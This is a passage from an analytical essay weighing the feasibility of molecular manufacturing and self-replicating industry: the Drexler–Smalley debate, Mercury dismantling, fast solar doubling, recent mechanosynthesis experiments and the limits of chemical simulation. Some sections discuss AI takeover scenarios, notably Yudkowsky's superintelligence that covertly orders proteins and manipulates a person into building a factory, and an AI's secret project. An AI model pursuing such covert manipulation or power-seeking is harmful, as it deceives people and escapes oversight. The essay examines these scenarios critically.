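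Rintamaki thinks the mathematics works well enough "to be interesting", even if real machines would be slower or weaker than the book suggests. That is modest support, because his review had covered only the first five chapters, and the most disputed claims are in the later chapters on errors, energy loss and mechanosynthesis.

Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation, interviewed five people who knew the field and found no generally accepted proof or refutation of the technology's feasibility. Most thought some form of it was possible in principle. Drexler and Phoenix thought a version powerful enough to be dangerous might take only a decade with heavy funding, but the other three expected it to take longer. One of those three, the physicist Richard Jones, doubted that soft machines made from protein-like molecules could ever build hard, diamond-like ones. Drexler prefers that route,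 so Jones's doubt is about how to build the first factory, and it would remain even if every calculation about the finished factory were right.

### The exchange with Smalley

Drexler's most prominent critic was Richard Smalley, who won the 1996 Nobel Prize in Chemistry for discovering fullerenes, cage-shaped carbon molecules. He attacked the idea in the September 2001 issue of *Scientific American*, which also carried Drexler's article *Machine-Phase Nanotechnology* (2001).

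Smalley first argued that a machine would need fingers to hold about ten atoms at once to control a reaction, and that so many fingers wouldn't fit in such a small space. He also argued that the fingers would be sticky, because an atom that bonded to one would stay attached. The Foresight Institute, which Drexler co-founded, quotes him as saying that putting every atom in its place "would require magic fingers".

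Drexler replied in an open letter, and he and Smalley then wrote three more. Baum (2003) published all four in *Drexler and Smalley make the case for and against 'molecular assemblers'*. Drexler said he had never proposed such fingers. His machines would position whole reactive molecules, whose atoms are already bonded together. Enzymes, the proteins that speed up reactions in cells, also do precise chemistry without fingers. Smalley then agreed that a machine using something like enzymes could do precise chemistry, so Drexler had the stronger argument on this point.

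Smalley then argued that enzymes work in water, so they can't build anything that is unstable in water, and that living things make no steel, copper or silicon crystals. A machine that relied on enzymes would have the same limits, while one that didn't would need a kind of chemistry that, he wrote, "has eluded us for centuries".

Drexler answered that his factory would contain neither enzymes nor cells. Machinery would bring the reactants together, and nearby groups of atoms could reproduce the useful effects of a solvent. Keeping molecules apart until they were needed would also prevent most unwanted reactions. Chemists already make metals, semiconductors and diamond without enzymes, and he proposed adding mechanical control to such methods. These existing methods show that useful chemistry isn't confined to water, but the factory would have to position each molecule, which they don't do.

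Smalley's last objection was that a reaction depends on many atoms moving in the right combination, while an arm can push a molecule in only a few directions. He accepted that pushing two molecules together would cause a reaction, but said it would usually be the wrong one. Drexler's answer was to choose different reactants, positions or products. Smalley thought the combinations that worked reliably would make "a very, very short list", and that anything better would need an enzyme-like structure around the reactants.

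This is the strongest of Smalley's arguments, and the letters could not settle it, because only detailed calculations and experiments on particular reactions can show how long the list is. A short list might be enough for a factory that made a few carbon structures, but it would rule out a machine that could make almost anything. Smalley ended by treating Drexler's failure to supply a working strategy as tacit agreement that the idea could not work. That was unfair, because Drexler could lack a strategy without agreeing that the idea was impossible.

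### What living cells prove

Cells are molecular machines that copy themselves. The bacterium *E. coli* weighs about 5 × 10⁻¹⁶ kilograms, and the fastest algae double every couple of hours. A bacterial ribosome, the machine that makes the cell's proteins, consists of about 55 proteins and several strands of RNA and can assemble itself in a test tube, according to the National Research Council's *Molecular Self-Assembly* (2006), a chapter in the US National Academies' review of federal nanotechnology research. Self-copying machinery is therefore physically possible at this scale and can work despite the shaking caused by heat.

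Cells are much weaker evidence that dry, diamond-like machines could work. The parts of a cell are mostly soft and use random thermal motion to find one another, whereas the parts in Drexler's designs are stiff and have to resist that motion. No known cell makes diamond gears. Every cell alive today came from an earlier cell, so cells don't show that anyone could make the first self-copying machine with industrial equipment.

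Biology may still be more flexible than Smalley suggested. The council notes that some bacteria grow in extreme environments and researchers have modified proteins to bind poison gas and explosives. An AI system might achieve a lot with altered cells without needing Drexler's machines, but it would then have to work with cells' weaknesses.

Congress had asked the council only whether molecular self-assembly was feasible for manufacturing. The committee decided that it was feasible for materials and simple devices, then considered factories like Drexler's. It found them hard to evaluate because many of the key ideas had not been demonstrated in a laboratory. Open Philanthropy points out that the committee identified no specific error in Drexler's calculations. But the committee observed that showing a structure would be stable "does not tell one how to build it", and concluded that nobody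 could yet predict which reactions such factories could perform, or their speed, efficiency and error rates. In *The Potential of Nanotechnology for Molecular Manufacturing*, an earlier report for the research organisation RAND, Nelson and Shipbaugh also considered the field too immature for a credible road map.

The committee recommended funding experiments to test the theory. By then researchers had placed single phosphorus atoms in silicon, slowly and with great difficulty. The committee also calculated that if the smallest features in mass-produced chips kept halving in size about every five years, industry would be patterning surfaces at the scale of atoms in about 40 years, in the mid-2040s. It warned that nobody could predict the actual course. Even with that ability, industry would still be far from building a factory that copies itself.

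### Dismantling Mercury

Armstrong and Sandberg's study is about much larger machines. They wanted to know how easily a civilisation could reach other galaxies, because easy travel makes it more puzzling that we see no aliens. They assume that people will eventually be able to copy anything that happens in nature, including self-replication and intelligence, and to automate any task that can be done.

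Their plan is to take Mercury apart to build a *Dyson swarm*, a huge number of mirrors and solar collectors orbiting the Sun. It starts with one square kilometre of solar panels on Mercury. Collectors turn a third of the sunlight into usable power, and a tenth of that power goes to throwing material into space. Half of the planet's material is suitable for collectors, and processing it and moving it into orbit takes five years. The new collectors send power back to Mercury, which speeds up the mining.

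On these figures, the first square kilometre of collectors would power the lifting of about five million tonnes in five years, enough material for more than 600 square kilometres of new collectors. At that rate, the sixth five-year round would use up the planet. In Armstrong and Sandberg's own simulation, dismantling the planet takes 31 years and 85 days, and most of the mass is removed in the last four years.

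The calculation models energy in detail but includes little about machinery. None of its five numerical assumptions limits how fast the mines, launchers and factories can multiply, so they have to grow as fast as the power supply, which increases several hundredfold every five years. If the machines took longer to copy than the collectors, the machines would limit how fast the whole system could grow.

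The swarm then powers electromagnetic launchers that fire probes at other galaxies. Each probe carries a *replicator*, the part that copies itself on arrival, and a rocket to slow it down. Tsiolkovsky's rocket equation, in a version corrected for relativity, gives the mass needed for braking:

Δv = c tanh[(I / c) ln(m₀ / m₁)]

Here Δv is the change in speed, c is the speed of light, I measures how much push the rocket gets from its fuel, and m₀ and m₁ are the masses before and after braking. The fuel needed rises extremely fast with speed. To stop a 30-gram replicator with a fusion rocket, a probe travelling at half the speed of light needs a mass before braking of about 20 kilograms. The figure is 13.6 tonnes at 80 per cent of the speed of light and more than a billion tonnes at 99 per cent.

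Armstrong and Sandberg choose 15-tonne fusion probes travelling at 80 per cent of the speed of light, which could reach about 760 million galaxies. Sending two to each, in case one hits a dust grain, takes about 1.4 × 10³⁰ joules. Allowing for losses in the launchers, the swarm would produce that energy in six hours.

The six-hour figure assumes that the replicator weighs 30 grams. Armstrong and Sandberg get that weight partly from acorns, the smallest of which weigh about a gram and can grow into trees that make more acorns. But an acorn lands on soil, with air and water, while their replicator would probably land on a bare asteroid. Their upper limit is a 500-tonne replicator that Robert Freitas designed in 1980, which would take 500 years to copy itself. With that replicator, the launches would use 11,400 years of the swarm's output. A patient singleton could wait that long, so the threshold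 argument holds even for the heavy design.

The study is much less useful for estimating when such a project could start. The 31 years begin only when automated mining on Mercury is ready to start, and Armstrong and Sandberg treat self-copying machines and AI as plausible "over the next few millennia". Epoch AI, however, describes the study as showing that humanity could launch such a project "within decades".

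Their argument also provides some evidence against itself. By their figures, civilisations in more than two and a half million galaxies could have reached us if they had set out two billion years ago at only half the speed of light, yet we see no sign that any has arrived. Perhaps hardly any such civilisations exist, or they don't want to expand. The journey may also be much harder than the calculations suggest.

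### Solar power that doubles in weeks

Damon Binder, who trained as a physicist, asks in *The AI industrial explosion part 4* (2026) how fast an energy system on Earth could reproduce itself if robots did all the work. He uses the *energy payback time*, which is how long a system takes to produce as much energy as was used to build it. A panel that takes 100 megajoules to make and produces 10 megajoules a day has an energy payback time of ten days. If all its output went into making more panels, their number would take at least about seven days to double, which is the payback time multiplied by 0.69.

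Today's large solar installations take about a year to generate the energy used to make them, largely because their makers design them to last decades. Binder designs everything to last one year. His panel is a plastic film weighing about 100 grams per square metre, which robots roll out over the ground and fix with steel staples. Its light-absorbing layers are half a micrometre thick. Iron-air batteries store power for the night, and aluminium cables carry it to the factories.

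With storage and 1,000 kilometres of cable, this system generates as much energy as it took to build in about 10 days. Binder then adds the energy that goes into the factories and the time needed to process materials and build the plants, which gives a shortest possible doubling time of 16 days. Across his four designs, this minimum ranges from 9 to 23 days, and it would still be a month or less with long transport delays.

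The result is impressive because most of the gain comes from thin materials and short lifetimes, which need no exotic physics. But it assumes decades of engineering progress. The panels use perovskites, a class of crystals that manufacturers don't yet use in this form at scale. The batteries need a catalyst that lasts a year, but in experiments it has lasted only hundreds of hours. Some of the factories are also much lighter than today's.

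More importantly, the 16 days are a limit on how fast energy production could grow, and the rest of the economy might grow more slowly. Binder thinks mining and smelting would probably keep up, but that robots, vehicles and computer chips might not, because they need long supply chains and advanced manufacturing. An Effective Altruism Forum user who reposted *How Fast Is Post-AGI Growth?*, Fin Moorhouse's 2026 interview with Binder, commented that Binder's analyses show that an industrial explosion is possible but give very little indication of how likely it is. This criticism is fair and applies to exploratory engineering in general.

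Binder leaves Drexler's technology out of the main calculation but doubts it would avoid these limits. Nanotechnology that stored power overnight and sent it across a country would still need batteries and cables, so its energy supply would take weeks to double. If it did everything locally, he can't rule out a doubling time of several days. *Nanosystems* gives a doubling time of less than three hours for production equipment. Both figures could be right if the molecular factories had plenty of power from elsewhere, but they would soon use it up.

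### From one tonne to a planet

Repeated doubling makes the starting size almost irrelevant. Mercury has a mass of 3.3 × 10²³ kilograms, so one tonne of equipment has to grow by a factor of 3.3 × 10²⁰ to match it. The number of doublings is the base-2 logarithm of that factor, about 68. Starting with 1,000 tonnes saves only ten of them. The time for each doubling matters far more:

| Time for one doubling | Time for 68 doublings |
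|---|---|
| One week | 1.3 years |
| One year | 68 years |
| Ten years | 680 years |

A doubling time of one week is shorter than Binder's limit allows for most of his designs. According to Forethought's *How Fast Is Post-AGI Growth?*, he estimates that the whole economy would double in about a year if robots replaced human labour but used familiar production methods. In Armstrong and Sandberg's plan, the collectors double about every seven months on average.

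The table assumes that the doubling time stays constant for 68 doublings, which is a strong assumption. Binder calculates the materials needed for solar systems producing from 18 terawatts, roughly the world's present power use, up to 6,000 terawatts, when they would cover all the land on Earth. That range spans only eight or nine doublings. Known reserves of iodine and caesium would run out near 100 terawatts, though he suggests extracting iodine from seawater and designing panels without caesium. After the land ran out, growth would have to continue in space, with different machines and without air or water. Binder's study covers growth on Earth and Armstrong and Sandberg's covers growth on Mercury, but neither works out how to get from one to the other.

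The difference between 1.3 and 680 years matters little to Bostrom's patient singleton but a great deal to an AI system with opponents. Even in the 1.3-year case, the first tonne must already contain everything needed to copy itself, and the 1.3 years don't include the time needed to build it.

### The method's record

Epoch AI acknowledges that it picked Tsiolkovsky's rockets and Clarke's satellites because they succeeded, so a fair test of exploratory engineering would also count the designs that led nowhere. Nobody has built NASA's 1980 design for a self-copying lunar factory or Freitas's probe from the same year, but both designs may be sound, since nobody has seriously tried to build them. The National Research Council compared Drexler's work with Tsiolkovsky's, but also with studies of *space elevators*, cables reaching from the ground into space. Nobody has built a space elevator,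 which would need materials much stronger than anyone can make at that length.

Tsiolkovsky and Clarke also had an easier task than the designers of self-copying machines, because a rocket can use parts from thousands of factories. A self-copying machine has to make all its own parts or be reliably supplied with the ones it can't make, and one missing part stops the copying.

Epoch AI argues that the method has an advantage over ordinary forecasting because it only requires finding a plausible route to a technology, given enough resources, without predicting when the technology will arrive. This is a reasonable defence of *Nanosystems* but a weaker one of Epoch AI's July 2026 proposal, because studies with explicit assumptions about AI labour would also have to estimate how long development takes.

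A study might assume that each AI system can replace a remote worker and runs on one Nvidia H100 chip. Researchers could then compare a large workforce of these systems thinking at human speed with one thinking 100 times faster, and estimate how soon each would develop nanotechnology. Epoch AI prefers this approach to estimating economic growth, because we couldn't tell from a hundredfold rise in world output whether anyone could build molecular machines or reach the stars.

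Changing the assumptions would also show which delays faster thinking can remove. In Armstrong and Sandberg's plan, better designers might shorten the five years between mining material and having a working collector in orbit, but faster thinking alone would not move the material sooner. In Drexler's case, the answer would depend on how many reactions failed in the laboratory before the AI workers found enough that worked. Binder's study, the only public one of its kind that Epoch AI could name, starts with abundant robot labour, so a fuller version would have to add the time needed to build the robots.

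## Experiments that place atoms by position

Drexler's factory relies on mechanosynthesis, and for decades the evidence that it could be done came mostly from calculations. Since December 2025, researchers at the Ottawa company CBN Nano Technologies have released three papers in which they press single molecules against a silicon surface to remove chosen atoms or add carbon. Their largest carbon pattern contains only 18 atoms, but they repeated several of the operations dozens or hundreds of times, so calculations can now use measured failure rates.

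### From sliding atoms to bonding them

A scanning tunnelling microscope (STM) has a sharp metal tip that hovers less than a nanometre, or a millionth of a millimetre, above a surface that conducts electricity. When the operator applies a voltage, some electrons cross the gap by a quantum effect called tunnelling. The current I falls very steeply as the gap d widens:

I ∝ e^(−2κd)

For a typical metal, κ is about 10 per nanometre, so widening the gap by 0.1 nanometres cuts the current to about a seventh. As the tip sweeps across the surface, a control system moves it up and down to keep the current constant. The record of those movements gives a picture in which single atoms can appear as bumps.

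The tip can also move atoms. In 1989 researchers at IBM used it to drag xenon atoms across a nickel surface and spell out the company's initials. But xenon sticks to nickel only weakly, and a solid machine part needs covalent bonds, the strong kind in which atoms share electrons. In the 1990s researchers learned to break single covalent bonds by using the tip's current to knock individual hydrogen atoms off silicon. A suitable gas then reacts only at the bare spots. Laboratories have made single-atom transistors this way, but the gas molecules arrive at random angles. According to *Inverted-Mode Scanning Tunneling Microscopy for Atomically Precise Fabrication* (Barrera, Thanabalasingam and colleagues, 2025), the method has achieved truly precise placement for only a few elements and molecules.

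Carrying the new atom on the tip and pressing it into place would avoid the random angles. But researchers rarely know exactly how the atoms at the end of a metal tip are arranged, and the arrangement can change whenever the tip touches something.

### The stalled diamond programme

Robert Freitas and Ralph Merkle, who described Drexler's designs in their survey of self-copying machines, tried in the early 2000s to turn the idea into an engineering programme. Their Nanofactory Collaboration planned to build with diamond. They hoped to master single operations, programmable assembly and mass parallel production by about 2023, and to have commercial factories by 2030.

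Almost everything they published was theoretical. One typical study simulated a cage-shaped tool that carried two carbon atoms to a diamond surface. The carbon bonded readily to the diamond but stayed bonded to the tool, so pulling the tool away tended to pull the carbon off again. A tool that held the carbon with germanium atoms left it on the diamond in only one of five simulated runs, and a version with silicon atoms never did. In a later, more detailed simulation, the germanium tool succeeded every time. The calculations also predicted that if two tools touched, they would fuse or one would pull hydrogen off the other.

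Philip Moriarty, a physicist at the University of Nottingham who had earlier criticised such proposals in detail, led the only experimental group in the collaboration. The group started on diamond in 2008 and after ten months had only a few blurred images. On silicon, an operator can repair a damaged tip by pushing it into the surface, where it picks up a fresh silicon end. Diamond is too hard for that, so the group had to move the tip to a metal sample, repair it there and bring it back. The group changed to silicon and had more success, including a tiny mechanical switch, but nobody in the collaboration ever placed carbon on diamond.

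By 2023 some of the work had moved into a private company, and the field looked almost inactive from outside, with hardly any publications in the previous ten years. Damian Allis, a co-author of the new papers, joined Nanofactory Corporation in 2008, according to Somewhereville's *Frontiers of Longevity Science*. The Canadian Bank Note Company bought Nanofactory in 2017, and the firm became CBN Nano Technologies. Freitas and Merkle are also co-authors of all three papers.

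### Turning the microscope round

The company's researchers solved the problem of the unknown tip by swapping the roles of the probe and the surface. Their moving probe is a silicon pyramid about 0.2 millimetres tall. Heating it to 1,200 °C for five minutes cleans the top and leaves a flat terrace, tens of nanometres across, of regularly spaced atoms. They scatter tall molecules on the opposite surface. Because each molecule is much narrower than the probe, the molecule acts as the tip, and the image shows the end of the probe. Barrera and colleagues call this *inverted-mode* STM.

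The researchers build on the end of the probe, and the molecules on the opposite surface serve as both microscope tips and reagents. Moving the probe over a different molecule changes the tip, and the new tip can immediately view the same atoms. Chemists make the molecules in bulk to a known structure, so the researchers know what reagent they are using, although the operator has to avoid molecules that have landed badly on the surface.

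The main tool molecule has a rigid cage with a germanium atom at the top and three legs that bond to the silicon below. Two carbon atoms stand on the germanium, and an iodine atom caps them until the operator raises the voltage to remove it. Other tools could carry different atoms. Somewhereville's *Molecular Tools for Non-Planar Surface Chemistry* (2025) describes an earlier design that carries one carbon atom with two hydrogens.

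In their December 2025 paper, Barrera and colleagues tested the simplest operation, pulling one hydrogen atom off a hydrogen-coated silicon surface. The operator removes the iodine cap, lines up the bare carbon end with a chosen hydrogen atom, sets the voltage to zero and brings the two surfaces together. If nothing happens, the operator goes 0.05 nanometres deeper on the next approach. They removed a single hydrogen atom in 27 of 28 trials, but it was the atom they had aimed at in only 20 of those 27. When they tried to remove a second atom beside the first, they removed an atom in all 24 trials and the intended one in 21.

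The only failure did the most damage. The tool apparently broke between two approaches, the next approach went too deep, and a large area lost its hydrogen. The researchers then had to recoat the probe, which would have destroyed anything they had built there.

### One carbon transfer

Adding atoms is harder than removing them, because the tool has to hold its load firmly on the way and then let go. Cowie, Deimert and colleagues (2026), in *Atomically precise mechanosynthesis of carbon structures on hydrogenated Si(100) by inverted-mode STM*, describe how they did it at 4 K, four degrees above absolute zero. The silicon atoms on the probe form rows with troughs between them, and a coat of hydrogen covers them. One transfer goes like this:

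1. The operator uses voltage pulses to remove two hydrogen atoms on opposite sides of a trough, which leaves two silicon atoms ready to bond.
2. Away from the building site, the operator raises the voltage until the tool loses its iodine cap.
3. The operator centres the tool under the two bare silicon atoms, sets the voltage to zero and switches off the automatic height control.
4. The probe approaches and retreats, going 0.05 nanometres deeper each time, and the operator takes a new picture after each attempt.
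5. At a critical distance, the outer carbon atom bonds to one of the silicon atoms. As the probe retreats, the bond between carbon and germanium breaks, and the two carbon atoms stay on the probe.
6. The carbon pair, briefly upright, tips over and bonds to the other silicon atom, so that it bridges the trough.
7. The operator moves the probe to a fresh tool molecule and takes a close-up of the result.

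The description of the fifth and sixth steps comes from simulations. No one observed them directly, since the microscope shows the surface and the state of the tool only before and after. The evidence that the new feature is a pair of carbon atoms is indirect but fairly good. The feature matches the simulated image, sits where no known silicon defect would, and looks the same each time.

The diamond tools had trouble with the fifth step in simulation, and the new tool looked little better in calculations. The calculated bond strengths were 5.200 electronvolts for carbon–germanium, the bond that needed to break, and 5.139 for carbon–silicon. This made the carbon–silicon bond slightly more likely to break, but in the laboratory the carbon–germanium bond broke nearly every time.

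Cowie and colleagues then repeated the transfer. Nine carbon pairs, or 18 atoms, make a pattern in the shape of an X. They also pressed a new pair onto one already in place, which made a bond between carbon and carbon and produced a chain of four atoms. Their most demanding structure has two such chains side by side and takes four transfers:

| Transfer | Successes | Rate |
|---|---|---|
| First carbon pair | 184 of 197 | 93% |
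| Second pair beside it | 71 of 73 | 97% |
| First pair extended to four atoms | 45 of 49 | 92% |
| Second pair extended to four atoms | 27 of 32 | 84% |

The last rate is the least certain, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from 68 to 93 per cent. Crowding seems to matter in this case, because the incoming carbon may attach to the neighbouring finished chain instead of the intended pair. Of the 24 failures in the table, nine pulled a hydrogen atom off the surface and 11 left one-off features that nobody could explain.

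### What a better tool can do

*Towards Atom-by-Atom Fabrication* (Blue, Morin and colleagues, June 2026) shows how much these rates depend on preparation. It reports tests of the same tool on bare silicon, without the protective hydrogen. The tool left its carbon behind in only 107 of 197 attempts (about 54 per cent), and often pulled a silicon atom out of the surface instead. The carbon could settle in any of three positions. The researchers could rarely plan more than about five operations in a row.

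They then redesigned the tool to make silicon removal the only outcome. They replaced the germanium atom with carbon, which holds the carbon pair more tightly, and shortened the legs so that the molecule could bind to the surface in fewer ways. The new tool removed silicon in all 63 attempts at 4 K and all 100 attempts at 77 K, roughly the temperature of liquid nitrogen. They used it to cut an L-shaped pit by removing about ten atoms.

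"All 100" means that the tool always took silicon and never left carbon. The surface didn't always end up as planned, because an operation sometimes knocked a second silicon atom loose and left it nearby. In one case the researchers spotted such an atom and removed it with another tool, a small example of error correction.

Biostasis' *Mechanosynthesis*, an article for people interested in cryonics (preserving bodies at low temperature in the hope of later revival), argues that these results support Drexler on the central point of his dispute with Smalley. Biostasis clearly wants the technology to work, but it is right on this point. Smalley had expected atoms to stick to whatever carried them, and here a tool carries carbon and releases it, in a vacuum and without water or enzymes.

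Smalley's better argument was that only a very short list of reactions would work reliably. So far the company's list has about four: remove hydrogen, remove silicon, add a carbon pair to silicon, and add a carbon pair to another carbon pair. The success of the redesigned tool suggests that careful design can lengthen the list, but four reactions are too few to show whether it will ever be long enough for a factory.

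### The arithmetic of long sequences

If each step succeeds with probability p and a single failure spoils the object, the chance of completing n steps is pⁿ. The four rates in the table multiply to about 70 per cent, the chance of making the two four-atom chains without a mistake. This figure is slightly too high, because the rates leave out any failures in preparing a site for the transfer.

If every step succeeded 97 per cent of the time, the best of the four rates, a sequence of 100 steps would succeed about 5 per cent of the time. A sequence of a million steps would have about 30,000 failures on average, and the chance of having none would be about 1 in 10¹³²²⁸. For an even chance of completing a million steps without a failure, the failure rate would have to fall from 3 per cent to about 1 in 1.4 million, a factor of about 43,000.

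The 100 successes in a row don't show that the redesigned tool is anywhere near that reliable. A tool that failed 3 per cent of the time would still get through about one in 20 runs of that length without a failure. Showing with 95 per cent confidence that a tool fails less than once in a million operations would take about three million operations without a failure.

Repair changes the sum a great deal. The operator inspects the site after every transfer, so a failure need not spoil the object if someone notices it, undoes it and tries again. If a fraction c of failures gets this treatment, the rate of lasting errors is roughly

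(1 − p)(1 − c)

At p = 0.97, a million good steps take only about 31,000 extra attempts. Getting c high enough is harder. Repairing 90 per cent of failures would still leave about 3,000 flaws in a million-step object. For an even chance of no flaws, only one failure in about 43,000 could go unrepaired. Removing a loose silicon atom once falls far short of demonstrating that reliability, and some failures, like the broken tool that stripped a whole area, also destroy good work.

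Another approach is to make small parts and throw away the bad ones. If each step succeeds 97 per cent of the time, about 74 per cent of ten-step parts come out right. A builder who abandoned each part at its first failure would need about 12 steps for every good one, so making 100,000 good parts, which contain a million useful steps, would take only about 1.2 million steps. The builder would then have to join the parts, and nobody has measured how often joining fails.

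A useful object might also tolerate some flaws. Drexler's simplest self-copying design could tolerate one error in 10⁸ operations, but a 97 per cent success rate gives three million times as many. So error rates don't rule out molecular manufacturing, but detection and repair would have to become far more reliable than anything in these experiments.

### What still separates this from a factory

Experiments now seem to have answered some of the old objections, at least on silicon. Researchers can tell what is on the end of the tool, find the intended site, leave carbon there and return to add more. Nobody has done any of this on diamond, the material Freitas and Merkle originally chose, and the new work mostly avoids that problem by using silicon.

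Speed is a bigger obstacle. Each transfer involves uncapping a tool, lining it up, approaching several times, taking a picture after each approach, and checking the result with another tool. If this took ten minutes, one microscope running day and night would need 19 years to make a million transfers. An arm in Drexler's factory would do a million operations in about a second.

Many probes working at once would help, but the present setup is hard to scale up. The molecules land at random, so if a thousand probes moved together as one block, they would rarely all have a tool in the right place beneath them. Either every probe would need its own fine controls or someone would have to set out the molecules in a regular pattern. The surfaces also have to be nearly parallel. In one example from Barrera and colleagues, a tilt of about one degree put the top terrace out of reach. Each tool can deliver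 its carbon only once, so a million transfers would use up a million molecules, and Biostasis lists reloading them among the unsolved problems.

In 2023 Moriarty pointed out that after 33 years of moving single atoms, nobody had used a scanning probe to assemble even a rudimentary three-dimensional structure. The new papers go part of the way by adding carbon to carbon, which building upwards requires, and by making an L-shaped pit that goes below the top layer of silicon. But the longest chain Cowie and colleagues made has four atoms, and it bends over so that both ends attach to the surface. A gear or a bearing would need many layers, each firm enough to support the next.

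The cold may be less of a barrier than it looks. By the spring formula used for Drexler's arms, thermal shaking grows with the square root of temperature, so going from 77 K to room temperature only about doubles it. But the carbon transfers all took place at 4 K, and going from there to room temperature multiplies the shaking by nearly nine. The formula also leaves out two other effects of heat: loose atoms wander more, and unwanted reactions become more likely. A factory could stay cold, as long as its products worked when warm.

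Self-copying is the furthest from being achieved. The equipment that places the atoms uses a vacuum chamber, a liquid-helium cooler, silicon chips from a clean room and molecules that chemists make in flasks, and it makes none of these. At ten minutes per two-atom transfer, one microscope would need about 190 years to place the 20 million atoms of Drexler's simplest self-copying machine, even if every transfer worked and the design were right.

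### How far to trust the results

Everyone who wrote these papers works or has worked for the company, which wants to sell the technology and has filed patents on it. The Canadian government paid for part of the research. Blue and colleagues disclose these interests. They keep the underlying data private as company property, but academics can ask for it. They used Microsoft Copilot to simulate journal reviewers' comments, but this does not replace review by people with access to the data.

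Biostasis treats independent replication as an open question. Another group would need the same kind of microscope and a supply of the tool molecules, so replication could take a while even if the results are sound. The results are more believable because the papers report unfavourable details, such as the off-target hydrogen atoms, the tools that break for unknown reasons and the 54 per cent figure. But it would take a second laboratory to show that the success rates don't depend on one team's skill or its choice of which trials to count.

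The history also gives some idea of what faster research could and couldn't achieve. It took more than 35 years to get from sliding xenon to bonding carbon at chosen sites, but few people were working on the problem for most of that time, so the delay is weak evidence of how long a huge AI workforce would take. Barrera and colleagues' earlier method of making flat silicon probes inside the microscope took anywhere from a few hours to a month to produce a good one. Their redesigned probes need five minutes of heating and can go through the process at least a dozen times, but the team had to spend time in the laboratory finding out which of their methods worked.

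## Whether computation can replace experiment

The team at CBN Nano Technologies had to test its methods at the microscope to find out which worked. Yudkowsky thinks a superintelligence could skip most of such testing. In his 2022 essay *AGI Ruin*, he imagines a system that emails DNA sequences to companies that make proteins to order, then persuades someone to mix the proteins. The proteins assemble into a crude factory, which builds better machinery. He offers this as a lower bound on what a superintelligence could do, so a flaw in this route would not refute him.

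In his story, no protein fails and has to be redesigned. The story therefore relies on the *one-shot claim* that a superintelligence could design a working new technology from existing data, with few or no experiments of its own.

Yudkowsky and Soares defend a more cautious version in *Won't AIs be limited by their ability to design and run experiments?*, another online supplement to their book. They accept that even very fast thinkers must sometimes wait for results, but argue that more thinking can reduce the need for experiments. A better reasoner may find the answer in existing data. It may also find a quicker test, run many rough tests at once, or build faster testing equipment. It can even skip the test by building a device that works if any of its ten best guesses is right.

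Their main example is Einstein. His general theory of relativity explained an oddity in Mercury's orbit that Newton's theory could not, so careful thinkers could tell that he was right before astronomers checked his prediction about starlight during the eclipse of 1919. Reasoning did get the answer before the experiment here, but the conditions were favourable, because astronomers had already measured the orbit and the theory left Einstein almost nothing to adjust. A molecular factory would have thousands of parts, each of which could fail for its own reasons.

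Building for ten guesses at once is also easier when each unknown affects only one part of the machine. If a design has six unknowns with ten possible answers each, 60 versions of the parts then cover every case. If the parts affect one another, there are a million combinations to consider.

### What the critics say

*Making Nanobots isn’t a one-shot process, even for an artificial superintelligence*, a post on the forum LessWrong, accepts that some complex machines work the first time. An experienced engineer can design a circuit board that does, but only because other people have already tested every chip on it. Nobody has a catalogue of tested parts for nanomachines, so the first experiments would have to measure how such parts behave. An AI system would need good laboratories to run those experiments.

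*Contra EY*, a reply to Yudkowsky's essay, looks at how long people have taken to develop new technologies. By its count, mass-produced aircraft came 27 years after the Wright brothers' first efforts, and LED lighting took at least 30 years to become useful. Lockheed designed and built the P-80 jet fighter in 143 days, but it had decades of earlier aircraft to learn from. The post concludes that an AI system would need at least 30 years before it could rely on robots instead of people.

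These dates are weak evidence for a minimum of 30 years, because they don't show how much of the time was spent waiting for experiments and how much passed before anyone thought of them. In *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024), Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, gives the example of CRISPR, a gene-editing tool adapted from a bacterial immune system. Biologists first noticed the system's DNA sequences in the 1980s, but took about another 25 years to realise that it could edit genes in general. A cleverer biologist might have saved much of that time.

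But the critics' argument works without the 30 years if new machinery requires even a few rounds of trial and error, since each round would delay a secret project. An AI system could avoid those rounds only if it could calculate the experiments' results.

### Why exact simulation becomes impossible

A superintelligence would not need experiments to discover the relevant laws, because they are already known. The Schrödinger equation describes how electrons behave in a molecule, and therefore which bonds form and break, but it is hard to solve.

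Electrons repel one another, so a program has to treat them together, storing a number for every possible arrangement of all of them. On a coarse grid with ten points in each direction, each electron has 1,000 possible places. A water molecule has ten electrons, which makes 1,000¹⁰, or 10³⁰, arrangements. Two water molecules have 10⁶⁰. Electrons are interchangeable, so the program can leave out many of these arrangements, but not nearly enough to help.

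Chemists have cleverer methods than a grid. *Full configuration interaction* gives the exact answer for a chosen set of orbitals, the basic patterns a program combines to describe the electrons. *Coupled-cluster* methods start by treating each electron as if it were affected only by the average of the others, then correct for electrons that move together. The CCSD version corrects for pairs, and CCSD(T) adds an estimate for groups of three. *Density functional theory* (DFT) tracks only the density of electrons at each point in space, which takes far less computation.

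*Quantum Advantage in Computational Chemistry?* (2025) lists how the cost of each method typically grows with N, the size of the problem. The table turns those rules into running times, assuming a first calculation that takes one hour:

| Method | Growth in cost | Twice the size | Ten times the size |
|---|---|---|---|
| DFT | N³ | 8 hours | 6 weeks |
| CCSD | N⁶ | 2.7 days | 114 years |
| CCSD(T) | N⁷ | 5.3 days | 1,140 years |
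| Full configuration interaction, starting from 20 orbitals | 4ᴺ | 125 million years | about 10¹⁰⁴ years |

In an hour, DFT can treat a much larger molecule than the exact method can, so the rows start at different sizes. How much each method gains from faster hardware matters more. With a computer a million times faster, a chemist could treat molecules 100 times as large using DFT and about seven times as large using CCSD(T), but the exact method would gain only ten orbitals. More hardware therefore can't make exact simulation practical for large molecules, and a superintelligence would have to use approximations too.

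### What the cheaper methods give up

Chemists want energies that are right to within about one kilocalorie per mole, a standard they call *chemical accuracy*. They need such precision because the rate of a reaction depends exponentially on the energy barrier E that the molecules have to cross:

rate ∝ e^(−E/RT)

Here R is the gas constant and T is the absolute temperature. At room temperature, an error of one kilocalorie per mole in the barrier changes the predicted rate by a factor of about five. An error of three changes it by a factor of about 160, which could easily make the wrong reaction look like the fastest one.

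CCSD often gives a reasonable picture but misses this target. Reaching it takes at least some correction for groups of three electrons, according to *Accelerating CCSD(T) on Graphical Processing Units (GPUs)* (2025). CCSD(T) usually suffices for ordinary molecules. But according to *The Convergence Frontier* (2026), a review of computing for drug discovery, it can fail for *strongly correlated* systems, in which no single arrangement of the electrons is a good starting point.

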